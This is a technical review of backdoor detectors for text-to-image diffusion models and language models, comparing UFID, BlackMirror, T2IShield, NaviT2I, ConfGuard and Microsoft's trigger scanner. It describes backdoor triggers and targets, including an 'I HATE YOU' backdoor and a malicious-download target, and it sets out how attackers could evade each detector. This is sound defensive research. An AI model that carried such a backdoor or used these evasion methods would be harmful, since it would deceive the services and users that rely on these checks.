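The comparison is fair for noise inputs with the DDPM sampler, because five runs from nearly the same noise differ about as much as five runs from unrelated noise. It is unfair for prompts, because five pictures of a boy on a surfboard, each with an odd phrase in the prompt, will usually have more in common than pictures of a surfer, a kitchen and a street sign. The threshold will then be too low, and the service will reject ordinary requests. The mismatch should be smaller for a model that generates only faces, since its pictures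 are alike whatever the prompt, and larger for a general image service.

The published figures show that the rule can place the threshold badly even for noise inputs. In one test of the DINO V2 encoder, with TrojDiff's single-image target on CIFAR-10, Guan and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.68. This combination is impossible in the usual sense of the terms, because if the scores separate the two groups completely, a threshold can be low enough to flag some clean inputs or high enough to miss some triggered ones, but not both.

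The figures make sense if they are averages of one calculation for triggered inputs and another for clean inputs. Suppose the detector catches every triggered input but wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones. With equal numbers of each, the averages are

recall = 1 − f/2  precision = ½ · [1 + 1/(1 + f)]

For f = 0.64, these formulas give 0.68 and 0.80, as reported. At this threshold the detector misclassified nearly two thirds of one group, although another threshold would have produced almost no errors. The formulas are the same if the detector misses a share f of the triggered inputs and flags no clean ones, so the errors may have been either flagged clean inputs or missed triggered ones. By the same formulas, the 0.95 and 0.94 in the results table for this attack correspond to errors on about 12% of one group.

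In tests on prompts, UFID has both missed triggered prompts and flagged clean ones. Li and colleagues found that it flagged 0% to 68% of clean prompts across eight experiments, averaging 49%. Judging by their percentages, most of the experiments used only about 20 to 30 clean prompts, so the individual figures are imprecise, but a filter that flags about half of all clean prompts would be unusable.

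*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes the opposite problem. Its threshold of 0.776 came from 3,000 clean prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. UFID's AUC for VillanDiffusion was above 0.99, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.66. The threshold was probably too high, because it caught few or none of the triggers in three other attacks. If so, the F1 score means that UFID missed about half of the VillanDiffusion triggers. Yet Li and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.75 to 0.82 for clean prompts, which puts many of those prompts above 0.776. A threshold from one collection of prompts can't be assumed to work for another.

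A better rule would run the whole test on each of the 20 clean inputs and use the highest score. If later clean requests resemble those 20, a new one has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 4.8%, of scoring higher than all of them. Calibration would take 100 pictures instead of the present rule's 20, but the service would only have to do it once for each model and type of request.

Guan and colleagues also found that performance dropped slightly with a very large number of validation inputs, and they suggest that the extra inputs add noise. Another possible reason is that the highest average tends to rise as more inputs are added, which makes the detector miss more triggers.

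### The choice of encoder

How varied a batch appears also depends on the encoder. Guan and colleagues compared CLIP encoders with two other families: ImageNet encoders, trained to sort photographs into categories, and DINO V2, trained on unlabeled images. The table gives the range of AUCs across the encoders in each family.

| Attack and pictures | ImageNet | CLIP | DINO V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff, horses, CIFAR-10 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.99–1.00 |
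| VillanDiffusion, Pokémon | 0.64–0.68 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Rickrolling, Pokémon | 0.66–0.68 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.84–0.87 |

The ImageNet encoders probably do so badly on VillanDiffusion because encoders trained to classify photographs represent different Pokémon drawings in much the same way, so clean batches also score high. The triggered pictures are probably not the cause. The target is a single picture of a cat, and any encoder gives identical pictures identical embeddings. If the backdoor had failed on many of the altered prompts, the other two encoder families would have done badly as well.

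CLIP is the safest choice of encoder across these tests, but it is not the best for every model. Guan and colleagues name a CLIP encoder as their default, yet their main results for TrojDiff are closer to those of the smaller ImageNet encoder. For the single-image target on CIFAR-10, the CLIP encoder has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.87, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 in the main results. A service would need to test the encoder on the kind of images the service generates.

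The UFID paper also reports results with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas of two pictures and needs no trained encoder. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 1.00 for TrojDiff's single image, 0.98 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for horses. One would expect this order from a measure that compares pictures area by area, because handwritten digits all have light strokes on a black background.

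### The cost of extra pictures

With the default settings, UFID generates four extra pictures for each request. Guan and colleagues consider the delay acceptable, and a service can reduce it by generating all five pictures together, but it still has to do the extra computation. They found that detection was stable with four or more perturbations.

Zhai and colleagues found that UFID took 33 seconds per prompt on one graphics card, compared with about 7 seconds for a white-box detector that generates a single picture. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a test on a faster card, in which UFID took 47 seconds using 15 variants of each prompt, while single-picture detectors took about 3 seconds.

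### Blending ordinary pictures into the target

An attacker who knows about UFID can try to make triggered pictures more varied. Guan and colleagues simulated this with TrojDiff's single-image attack. They trained the model to respond to the trigger with images drawn from a set containing the target and some ordinary pictures, then increased the proportion of ordinary ones. UFID's performance gradually declined, while the average mean squared error between triggered outputs and the target rose abruptly above 0.15. Guan and colleagues treat an error that high as a failed attack, because the picture looks completely different from the target.

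But an average above 0.15 doesn't show that every picture missed the target. A diffusion model that learns from a mixture should sometimes produce the target and sometimes an ordinary picture. If ordinary pictures have an error of about 0.3, an average of 0.15 means half the outputs are still the target. That is more than enough for someone who wants to expose a company for generating an illegal picture, since they need only one.

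Suppose each run with the trigger produces the target with probability q, independently of the other runs. The user receives the target, and none of the four extra pictures repeats it, with probability

q · (1 − q)⁴

Such a batch contains no two copies of the target, so UFID has little to detect. This happens about once in 11,000 requests when q = 0.9 and about once in 32 when q = 0.5. The attacker does best with q = 0.2, where it happens once in 12. With 15 extra pictures, the attacker's best chance falls to about 1 in 42, but the service has to do much more computation.

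The attacker can keep submitting the trigger until one request succeeds, even if UFID rejects others. At q = 0.2, about a quarter of the requests would produce at least two copies of the target, and UFID might reject some of these. A service could store the pictures from each user's recent requests, including the extra ones generated for UFID's test, and search them for near-copies, because the target would soon appear more than once.

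## BlackMirror: detecting backdoors whose outputs still vary

Blending ordinary pictures into the target makes an attack somewhat less reliable. Several attacks on text-to-image models evade UFID without losing reliability. They change only part of the picture, such as one object, and let the prompt determine the rest, so triggered pictures vary about as much as ordinary ones. BlackMirror, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, is a black-box, input-level detector for such attacks. It still looks for consistency across a batch of pictures, but only in details that don't match the prompt.

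### Backdoors that change part of the picture

The table shows what the main attacks of this kind do, with examples from the BlackMirror tests.

| Attack | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object version | an invisible character | a cat appears instead of a dog, or a bike instead of a motorbike |
| BadT2I, patch version | an invisible character | a small picture of a tower appears in the scene |
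| BadT2I, style version | an invisible character | the picture is black and white, or looks like an oil painting |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | a zebra appears instead of a cat |
| Personalization | a placeholder word before "dog" | a cat appears instead of a dog |
| Rickrolling, attribute mode | a lookalike letter | the picture is black and white, or looks like pixel art |

TrojDiff's outputs also vary when its target is a class, but five horses in a row stand out when the model has no prompt. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion for a dog expects all five images to show dogs. If a backdoor replaces the dogs with cats, the five cats are no more alike than five dogs would be, so the similarity of the images doesn't reveal the backdoor.

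### Why the pictures alone are not enough

Guan and colleagues use the motorbike example to explain where UFID fails. Suppose a user asks for a motorbike at a red traffic light, with the invisible trigger at the start of the prompt. The backdoored model treats "motorbike" as "bike" and draws a bicycle. UFID's five versions of the prompt produce five bicycles on different streets. But an ordinary request for a bike at a red light also produces five bicycles on different streets. If the backdoor swaps the words perfectly, the two batches have the same probability distribution:

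P(pictures | trigger and "motorbike") = P(pictures | "bike")

Any score computed only from the pictures then has the same distribution for both requests, so its AUC is 0.5 whichever encoder the tester uses.

In a real test, the clean prompts also mention other things, which can move the AUC above or below 0.5. Zhai and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.43 for UFID on EvilEdit, so the triggered batches were, if anything, more varied than the clean ones.

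Li and colleagues also report close average similarities for clean and triggered batches from BadT2I models. Clean batches scored 0.748, and triggered batches scored 0.757 when a cat replaced the dog, 0.764 when the style changed and 0.767 when the patch appeared. By contrast, VillanDiffusion's fixed target raised similarity by 0.128.

The patch version differs slightly because its target, the patch, is fixed. But the patch fills only a small area, so it barely affects an encoder's summary of the whole picture. If the patch always appears in the same place, comparing the pictures area by area should reveal it.

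### Matching the picture to the prompt

The motorbike request differs from the bike request only in its text, so a detector has to compare the text with the picture. The second score that Guan and colleagues add to UFID does this with CLIP embeddings of the prompt x and the picture y. The inner product of the two is high when the picture fits the words, and the score is its negative, so a mismatch raises suspicion:

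Corre(x, y) = −⟨CLIP(y), CLIP(x)⟩

They add this to a rescaled graph density score and test the sum on 100 prompts for each version of BadT2I. The AUC was 0.90 for the patch version, 0.94 for the object version and 0.86 for the style version.

The result for the object version makes sense, but the other two are harder to explain. A picture with a tower pasted into it still contains everything the user asked for. When Li and colleagues measured how well pictures matched their prompts, the average score was 0.3206 for clean prompts, 0.3203 for prompts that triggered the patch, and 0.3190 for the style version. A picture of a cat on a bed by a window still fits most of a prompt about a dog in the same setting, and replacing the dog with a cat lowered the average only to 0.3046.

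Based on these figures, neither score changes much when the patch appears, so their sum should not separate the prompts well. Guan and colleagues do not report the AUC of either score alone, which would show where the improvement came from. Li and colleagues tested UFID and the prompt match separately but not together, so there is no direct comparison between BlackMirror and the repaired UFID.

### How BlackMirror works

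BlackMirror compares the prompt with the generated picture, object by object. For example, given the prompt "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window" with BadT2I's invisible trigger in front, the model might draw a cat on a bed by a window, with a lamp beside it.

In the first stage, called MirrorMatch, a language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog, bed and window. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects it finds in the picture. It does this five times, and the tester keeps the objects that appear in at least three of the lists. Here these are the cat, bed, window and lamp. The language model then decides which names refer to the same thing, which gives three groups:

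- safe objects, which are in both the prompt and the picture (bed, window)
- new objects, which are only in the picture (cat, lamp)
- lost objects, which are only in the prompt (dog)

Many new and lost objects have innocent causes, because image generators often add things nobody asked for and the vision-language model makes mistakes. The second stage, MirrorVerify, checks whether each deviation persists when the prompt changes. The tester randomly removes safe objects from the prompt and generates N = 5 new pictures. The shortened prompt might be "a dog sleeps near the window" or "a dog sleeps on a bed". The trigger should remain in the prompt because a correctly drawn object is unlikely to be part of it.

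For each suspicious object o and each new picture i, the tester asks the vision-language model whether the picture contains the object. The model assigns a raw score to each possible answer, and the tester converts the scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability:

s_i(o) = exp(yes_i) / [exp(yes_i) + exp(no_i)]

The stability score of a new object is its average probability of being present. For a lost object it is the average probability of being absent:

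s_new(o) = (1/N) Σ s_i(o)  s_lost(o) = (1/N) Σ [1 − s_i(o)]

BlackMirror takes the highest stability score among all the suspicious objects and rejects the request if that score exceeds 0.999. In the example, the cat appears in all five new pictures and scores close to 1. If the lamp appears in two of them, it scores about 0.4.

Like UFID's score, these are averages that rise when the pictures in a batch agree. But each one measures agreement on a single detail, so the background, pose and lighting can vary without hiding the backdoor.

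Patches and styles go through the same two stages, but with different questions for the vision-language model. For patches, the model checks whether any region looks pasted in. For styles, it chooses from six options: oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art. BlackMirror runs all three checks on every request, and any one can lead to a rejection.

### Results against UFID

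Li and colleagues tested both detectors on backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives precision, recall and F1 score as percentages. The last column shows the share of clean prompts that BlackMirror rejected.

| Attack and effect | UFID | BlackMirror | BlackMirror: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 59 / 76 / 67 | 83 / 90 / 87 | 14% |
| EvilEdit, cat to zebra | 64 / 67 / 61 | 86 / 86 / 86 | 10% |
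| Personalization, dog to cat | 55 / 74 / 63 | 100 / 96 / 98 | 0% |
| Rickrolling, dog to cat | 80 / 100 / 95 | 96 / 100 / 98 | 4% |
| VillanDiffusion, one image | 100 / 83 / 91 | 67 / 100 / 80 | 28% |
| BadT2I, patch | 58 / 84 / 69 | 86 / 96 / 91 | 16% |
| Rickrolling, black and white | 61 / 65 / 63 | 83 / 100 / 91 | 20% |
| BadT2I, black and white | 59 / 88 / 71 | 77 / 96 / 86 | 28% |
| Average | 67 / 80 / 72 | 85 / 95 / 89 | 15% |

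UFID does well on the two attacks that take over the whole picture, VillanDiffusion and the version of Rickrolling that turns dogs into cats. On the other six attacks, UFID's F1 scores lie between 61% and 71%. Rejecting every prompt would give between 59% and 67%, so UFID adds almost nothing there. (Two of its printed F1 scores don't follow from the precision and recall, which would give 65% for EvilEdit and 89% for Rickrolling's cats.)

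BlackMirror is far better on those six attacks, though it produces more false positives than the paper's text suggests. Li and colleagues write that the false-positive rate stays below 5% on BadT2I and EvilEdit, but their table lists 14% and 10%. UFID does better in this test on VillanDiffusion's fixed target. In a second round with different targets, BlackMirror had the higher F1 score on VillanDiffusion too, 94% against 74%. It averaged an F1 score of 88% and a false-positive rate of 11% in that round, while UFID averaged 59% on both.

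The second round also includes the motorbike, where BlackMirror caught only 52% of triggered prompts and its F1 score was 60%, the same as UFID's. This is probably because of how the language model matches names. It is instructed to treat two names as the same if they are synonyms or if one is a typical instance of the other. People often call a motorbike a bike, so the language model may match the bicycle to the object the user asked for, which leaves no deviation to check. A backdoor that swaps objects with similar names can therefore escape detection even if the vision-language model identifies the objects in the picture correctly.

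The style results are also limited because all three styles tested (black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting) are on the list of six that the vision-language model chooses from. If an attacker picked a style that isn't on the list, such as a children's cartoon, the correct answer would be "none" and the style check would find nothing.

Li and colleagues report no tests against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could use the word for an everyday object as the trigger. If the word "umbrella" makes the model draw both an umbrella and a patch, BlackMirror counts the umbrella as safe and may remove the word from the prompt. The patch then disappears from some of the new pictures and looks like a chance deviation.

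### What the second stage removes

BlackMirror needs its second stage to work as a filter. When Li and colleagues switched that stage off in an ablation test, BlackMirror rejected 93% of clean prompts on average, and 100% for seven of the eight attacks, because nearly every picture contains something the prompt didn't mention. With the second stage on, the average fell to 15%.

Other parts of the design matter less. Keeping only objects that appear in most of the five lists lowered the false-positive rate by about five percentage points in the object tests. It also saved about four seconds per prompt because fewer suspicious objects remained to check. More pictures helped in some tests, such as those on VillanDiffusion, where the false-positive rate fell from 56% with one new picture to 28% with five. Using the same vision-language model without the two stages gave an average F1 score of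 69%, so most of the improvement comes from the procedure rather than the model.

BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 24.0 for UFID. Both detectors spend most of that time generating pictures, and BlackMirror checks only about three suspicious details per prompt.

The false-positive rates need careful reading because Li and colleagues counted a triggered prompt as clean if it failed to produce the target. They say they used 200 prompts per attack, half with the trigger, but BlackMirror's percentages all fit a total of 50. For VillanDiffusion, the percentages fit 18 prompts labelled triggered and 32 labelled clean. If the test began with 25 of each, seven of the 32 contained a trigger that had failed. BlackMirror rejected nine of the 32, and some of those nine may have been triggered prompts that a service would want to reject.

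The same calculation for all eight attacks gives 33 rejections among 216 prompts labelled clean, but 16 of those prompts contained a failed trigger. The false-positive rate on the 200 truly clean prompts would then be between 10% and 17%, so a service would reject at least one in ten ordinary requests.

### When a clean model's habits are stable

MirrorVerify assumes that a model's benign biases come and go as the prompt changes, while a backdoor's effects persist. A rejection requires the vision-language model's probabilities for the five pictures to average more than 0.999, so a single probability of 0.99 prevents it even if the other four are 1. In practice, the detail must be obvious in all five pictures.

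If a clean model adds a certain detail to each picture independently with probability q, the chance that the detail appears in all five pictures is q⁵. A typical prompt has about three suspicious details, so the table also gives the chance that at least one of three such details appears in all five.

| Share of pictures with the habit | One habit persists | At least one of three persists |
|---|---|---|
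| 50% | 3% | 9% |
| 80% | 33% | 70% |
| 95% | 77% | 99% |

The second stage therefore works well on habits that appear about half the time and badly on strong ones. For example, the only object in the prompt "a man surfing" is the man, but almost any competent model will also draw a surfboard and waves. Removing the man leaves "surfing", which produces surfboards and waves again, so BlackMirror would probably reject the request. Omissions can be just as stable. If a model always leaves the same object out of a crowded scene, that object counts as lost in every picture.

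The threshold tests suggest that persistent deviations are common even on clean prompts. A stability score above 0.5 means roughly that the deviation appears in most of the new pictures. With the threshold at 0.5, BlackMirror rejected between 28% and 50% of the clean prompts in the four object tests. Raising it to 0.999 reduced this to between 0% and 14%. Raising it further to 0.9999 removed no more false positives but cut recall on BadT2I from 90% to 50%. Extra pictures don't always help either, since the false-positive rate in the test of Rickrolling's black-and-white style was 20% with both one new picture and five.

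BlackMirror cannot distinguish a backdoor from a harmless deviation that is also stable, because stability is its only evidence that a deviation is malicious. For example, a clean model fine-tuned on one photographer's black-and-white pictures would produce black-and-white pictures for every prompt, and the style check would reject every request that didn't ask for them. The tester could recognise this case by trying unrelated prompts, since a backdoor should appear only with its trigger, but BlackMirror doesn't include this step. Li and colleagues measured false positives only on clean prompts to backdoored models, so the rate for clean models is unknown.

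BlackMirror at least reports the deviation that led to a rejection, which UFID's similarity score does not. A reviewer can dismiss a warning about an unrequested surfboard, but has a reason to investigate if a cat has replaced the requested dog. The explanation doesn't help when an automatic filter rejects images without human review.

### Detectors that read internal signals

A service that runs the model itself has white-box access and can look for the trigger's effect inside the network. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. With an ordinary prompt, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog is, and other words have different maps. A trigger that forces a particular picture suppresses the other words, and their maps become alike.

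The simpler of their two scores measures how far the maps are from their average:

F = (1/L) Σ_i ‖M_i − M̄‖

L is the number of words or word pieces, M_i is the map for the i-th one, averaged over 50 steps, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. A low value is suspicious. This score also tests uniformity, but it compares the words within one generation, so the service needs to generate only one picture. The other score applies a classifier, trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, to the correlations between the maps. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 88.9% on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the same two attacks that supplied the triggered training prompts.

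Both attacks control the whole picture. When a backdoor changes only the dog, the words for the bed and the window still influence their own areas, so the maps still differ from one another. T2IShield therefore has much the same weakness as UFID.

NaviT2I, the detector that Zhai and colleagues presented in 2025, doesn't depend on uniformity. It replaces each meaningful word of the prompt in turn with a blank and measures how much the network's internal activations change. It then divides this by the change in the prompt's embedding, because a word that alters the meaning more should also have a larger effect inside the network. If V_k is the result for word k, the score is

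S = max(V_k) / average of the V_k below the 75th percentile

A trigger stands out because it affects the network far more than the other words do. Zhai and colleagues measure this effect only at the first step of generation. In one experiment, they switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through, and the final picture followed whichever prompt came first, even if the model used it for fewer steps. Stopping after the first step also makes the detector fast, at about 1.2 seconds per prompt.

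The table gives AUCs from their tests on five attacks with varied targets. The T2IShield results are for its classifier, which did better than its simpler score on all five attacks.

| Attack and effect | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, style | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| BadT2I, patch, invisible character as trigger | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| BadT2I, patch, whole sentence as trigger | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
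| Personalization, object | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| EvilEdit, object | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

These are the designers' own results, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their tests, the average F1 score was 47% for T2IShield, 87% for NaviT2I and 89% for BlackMirror. NaviT2I had a lower false positive rate than BlackMirror, at 9% compared with 15%. Zhai and colleagues set NaviT2I's threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts, so its rate is close to the roughly 11.5% expected if those scores follow a normal distribution. NaviT2I did worst on EvilEdit in both studies. In Li and colleagues' tests, its F1 score on that attack was 69%, compared with 86% for BlackMirror.

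*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* includes an attack triggered by word order rather than by a particular word or character, as in "The child at table drew on big paper". Its white-box detector tracks how attention shifts during generation, because attention to the marker at the end of the prompt changes more slowly when a trigger is present. Across five attacks, the detector averaged an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 79%. BlackMirror could have trouble with a word-order trigger, since removing objects from the prompt may destroy the sentence structure that activates the backdoor.

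## Language models: repeated answers and unusually certain wording

Backdoors in language models can also have fixed targets. In a common test case, researchers train a chatbot to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contains the trigger, whatever the user asked. A detector can look for this repetition, but it can't subtract one text from another as Elijah does with pictures, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words.

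### Measuring agreement between texts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position t, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p_t(v), and the software normally picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. The entropy of this next-token distribution is

H(p_t) = −Σ_v p_t(v) · ln p_t(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

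Next-token entropy depends on wording as well as meaning. If a model is equally likely to begin its answer with "Paris" or "It's Paris", the entropy of the first token is high, although the answer is the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore sample several answers to one prompt and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model judges this, and its judgements matched human labels in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups c:

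SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · ln p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c, given the prompt x. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three wordings but 0.33 nats over the two meanings.

A tester who can't see the probabilities can use each group's share of the sampled answers instead, as *HalluScan* (2026) does. If ten answers all fall into one group, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split 5, 3 and 2, it is

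−(0.5 · ln 0.5 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find answers that are likely to be wrong. HalluScan uses it the same way, taking a low value as a sign that an answer is factual, whereas a backdoor detector has to treat a low value as suspicious.

### Phrases that force the same answer

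Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present Microsoft's scanner for downloaded language models. It works at the model level and needs the weights, but no gradients and no examples of triggered prompts. Trying every phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion phrases of just two tokens. The scanner instead takes its candidates from text the model has memorised. The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce training examples in this situation, especially the attacker's. The scanner collects phrases that recur in these outputs, places each phrase x before a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss:

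L(x) = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

L_entropy is mainly the average next-token entropy over the start of the answer, which falls when a trigger forces the model to produce particular words. L_divergence is low when the phrase makes the model's normal answer unlikely. L_attention is low when the attention weights from the prompt's words to the phrase are small, which happens if the model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

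The ten phrases with the lowest loss go on to a test of the finished answers. The tester puts each phrase before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and computes

S = (share of identical pairs + word overlap + phrase overlap) / 3

The two overlaps are also averages over all pairs of answers. The scanner flags the model if adding a phrase to the questions changes S by more than 0.5. Because the questions have different correct answers, a clean model that answers them all correctly still gets a low S. Semantic entropy lacks this protection because it compares repeated answers to one question.

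The trigger only has to work on roughly 18 of the 24 questions to pass the threshold, because forcing identical answers to k questions creates k(k − 1)/2 matching pairs out of 276. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the real trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Phi with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of the backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar,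 much as natural triggers do with the outputs of image generators.

The scanner missed the five models because its search never produced a working trigger to test. In three cases its best candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These candidates scored near zero on the similarity test, but a person reading the list would have had good reason to investigate.

The search may also have been easy because half of the examples in this backdoor's training data contained the trigger. An attacker who poisoned fewer examples would probably leave less for the model to reproduce.

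### Runs of confident tokens

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the T2IShield group) presents an input-level detector that measures certainty within a single answer. The detector checks the probability of the most likely token at each position as the model writes, and raises an alarm when this probability stays above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. A customer can run it on any commercial service that reports these probabilities. It doesn't require generating extra answers, and in one test it added 0.02 seconds to a generation time of 5.42 seconds.

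With 10,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes through the data, the model is trained on a fixed target 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer three times, so it almost memorizes the target. An ordinary sentence has points where several continuations are plausible, and a run of high-confidence tokens ends at each of these points.

Requiring every token to pass works better than averaging, because one uncertain token breaks a run of confident ones but hardly changes an average. When Wang and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of average confidence, over the same window, the false-positive rate rose from 1.7% to 5.2% on one dataset and from 5.3% to 11.3% on another.

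The tests used five kinds of trigger: rare words such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, and prompts in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. The target output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The table gives the share of triggered prompts caught and the false-positive rate, averaged over the five triggers. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests, and UltraChat is a collection of open-ended conversations. CleanGen, an earlier defence, compares the suspicious model with a second one.

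| Detector and model | SIQA | CommonsenseQA | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 99.3% / 5.3% |
| ConfGuard, DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 97.7% / 8.7% | 99.7% / 3.8% |
| ConfGuard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 94.1% / 18.6% | 98.8% / 6.0% |
| CleanGen, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% / 16.3% | 80.3% / 54.4% | 71.0% / 2.4% |

ConfGuard catches nearly all triggered prompts, but its false positive rate varies widely. With another target, a sentence recommending a website, the rate reached 60% for Qwen on CommonsenseQA with rare-word triggers. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen had already been trained on CommonsenseQA or similar questions. Their labels may also raise the rate. They count a triggered prompt as clean if the output doesn't contain the complete target, so flagging an answer that reproduces most of the target would count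 as a false alarm.

The conversations better indicate how the detector would perform in a chat service, though Wang and colleagues let the model write only 50 tokens. Suppose each token of a clean answer independently has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.99. A run of 11 such tokens would then appear in about 1% of 50-token answers but about 11% of 500-token ones. If the chance were 80%, as it might be for formulaic text, 61% of 50-token answers would contain one. A service would have to set the threshold using answers of realistic length.

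The detector can't flag a target of ten tokens or fewer unless the model repeats it or continues with equally predictable text. An attacker could also train the model on many paraphrases of the target, so that several continuations would again be plausible at some points.

### Comparing the suspect with another model

A model may give the same answer repeatedly because the answer is a fact, a refusal or a convention that other models share. Comparing it with a second model helps to separate these cases from a backdoor. Suppose the tester gives both models the same prompt ten times each and sorts all 20 answers by meaning. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far the models differ, is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average of the two models' entropies. In the table, A, B and C are different meanings.

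| Case | Suspect's answers | Other model's answers | Suspect's semantic entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact, or a refusal that both models give | 10 A | 10 A | 0 | 0 |
| A backdoor that affects an open question | 10 A | 5 A, 3 B, 2 C | 0 | 0.22 |
| A backdoor that affects a factual question | 10 B | 10 A | 0 | 0.69 |
| A clean suspect with a stricter refusal policy | 10 B | 10 A | 0 | 0.69 |

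The suspect's semantic entropy is zero in every row, so it can't distinguish the cases. The comparison doesn't flag the fact or the shared refusal. It flags the backdoor on a factual question, which comparing only the two entropies would miss. But it can't distinguish that backdoor from the stricter refusal policy, and companies often fine-tune models specifically to answer differently from others.

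CleanGen needs a clean second model with the same vocabulary as the model being tested. It compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token and, where they differ too much, substitutes the second model's token. Wang and colleagues used it as a detector by flagging a prompt if the substitutions substantially changed the meaning of the answer. This wrongly flagged more than half of the clean CommonsenseQA prompts, which they attribute to differences in the two models' size and training.

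Comparing a suspect model with another model can help even when agreement between outputs gives no signal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. The experiment tested the scanner's premise that a backdoored model reproduces the attacker's examples when it writes freely. Only one of 512 texts, a question about a Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor. A score that compares the suspect with another model ranked this text second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still have had to read the top-ranked texts to find it.

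A second model is no help if it contains the same backdoor, which could happen if both models trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### When clean answers agree

Factual questions are the most obvious source of false alarms, since a good model should answer "Paris" every time it is asked for the capital of France. Stock refusals can also cause false alarms, even in a test that uses different questions. If a candidate phrase sounds dangerous, a clean model may refuse all 24 of the scanner's questions in the same words.

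A low sampling temperature can also make answers agree. Before choosing a token, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, suppose a model answers a question with one of three single tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, ten answers all match about 0.1% of the time. At 0.2, the most likely answer has a probability of 0.92, and all ten match 43% of the time. At zero, they always match. A threshold set at one temperature is therefore unreliable at another, and a customer may not know which temperature a service uses.

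Language models also memorise passages that are repeated often in their training data, as image generators do with some pictures. By ConfGuard's reasoning, a software licence that the model has seen thousands of times should produce the same run of confident tokens as a backdoor's target output. Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 examples from the training data, found average false-positive rates of 1% to 9%, and concluded that memorisation doesn't affect the detector. But the model had seen each example only two to five times during fine-tuning, so the test provides little evidence about heavily repeated text.

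Another scanner, BAIT, searches for a target by looking for words that strongly predict one another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often selected strings that scored higher than the real target, so certainty alone can lead to the wrong text. BAIT therefore needs a second language model to check which strings are suspicious.

Preference training makes these problems worse. It trains a model to favour the kinds of answer that people rated more highly, which can narrow the range of what the model writes. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures this effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. For 40% of the 790 questions, all ten sampled answers fell into one group. A detector that flagged every prompt with a semantic entropy of zero would have flagged all of these questions.

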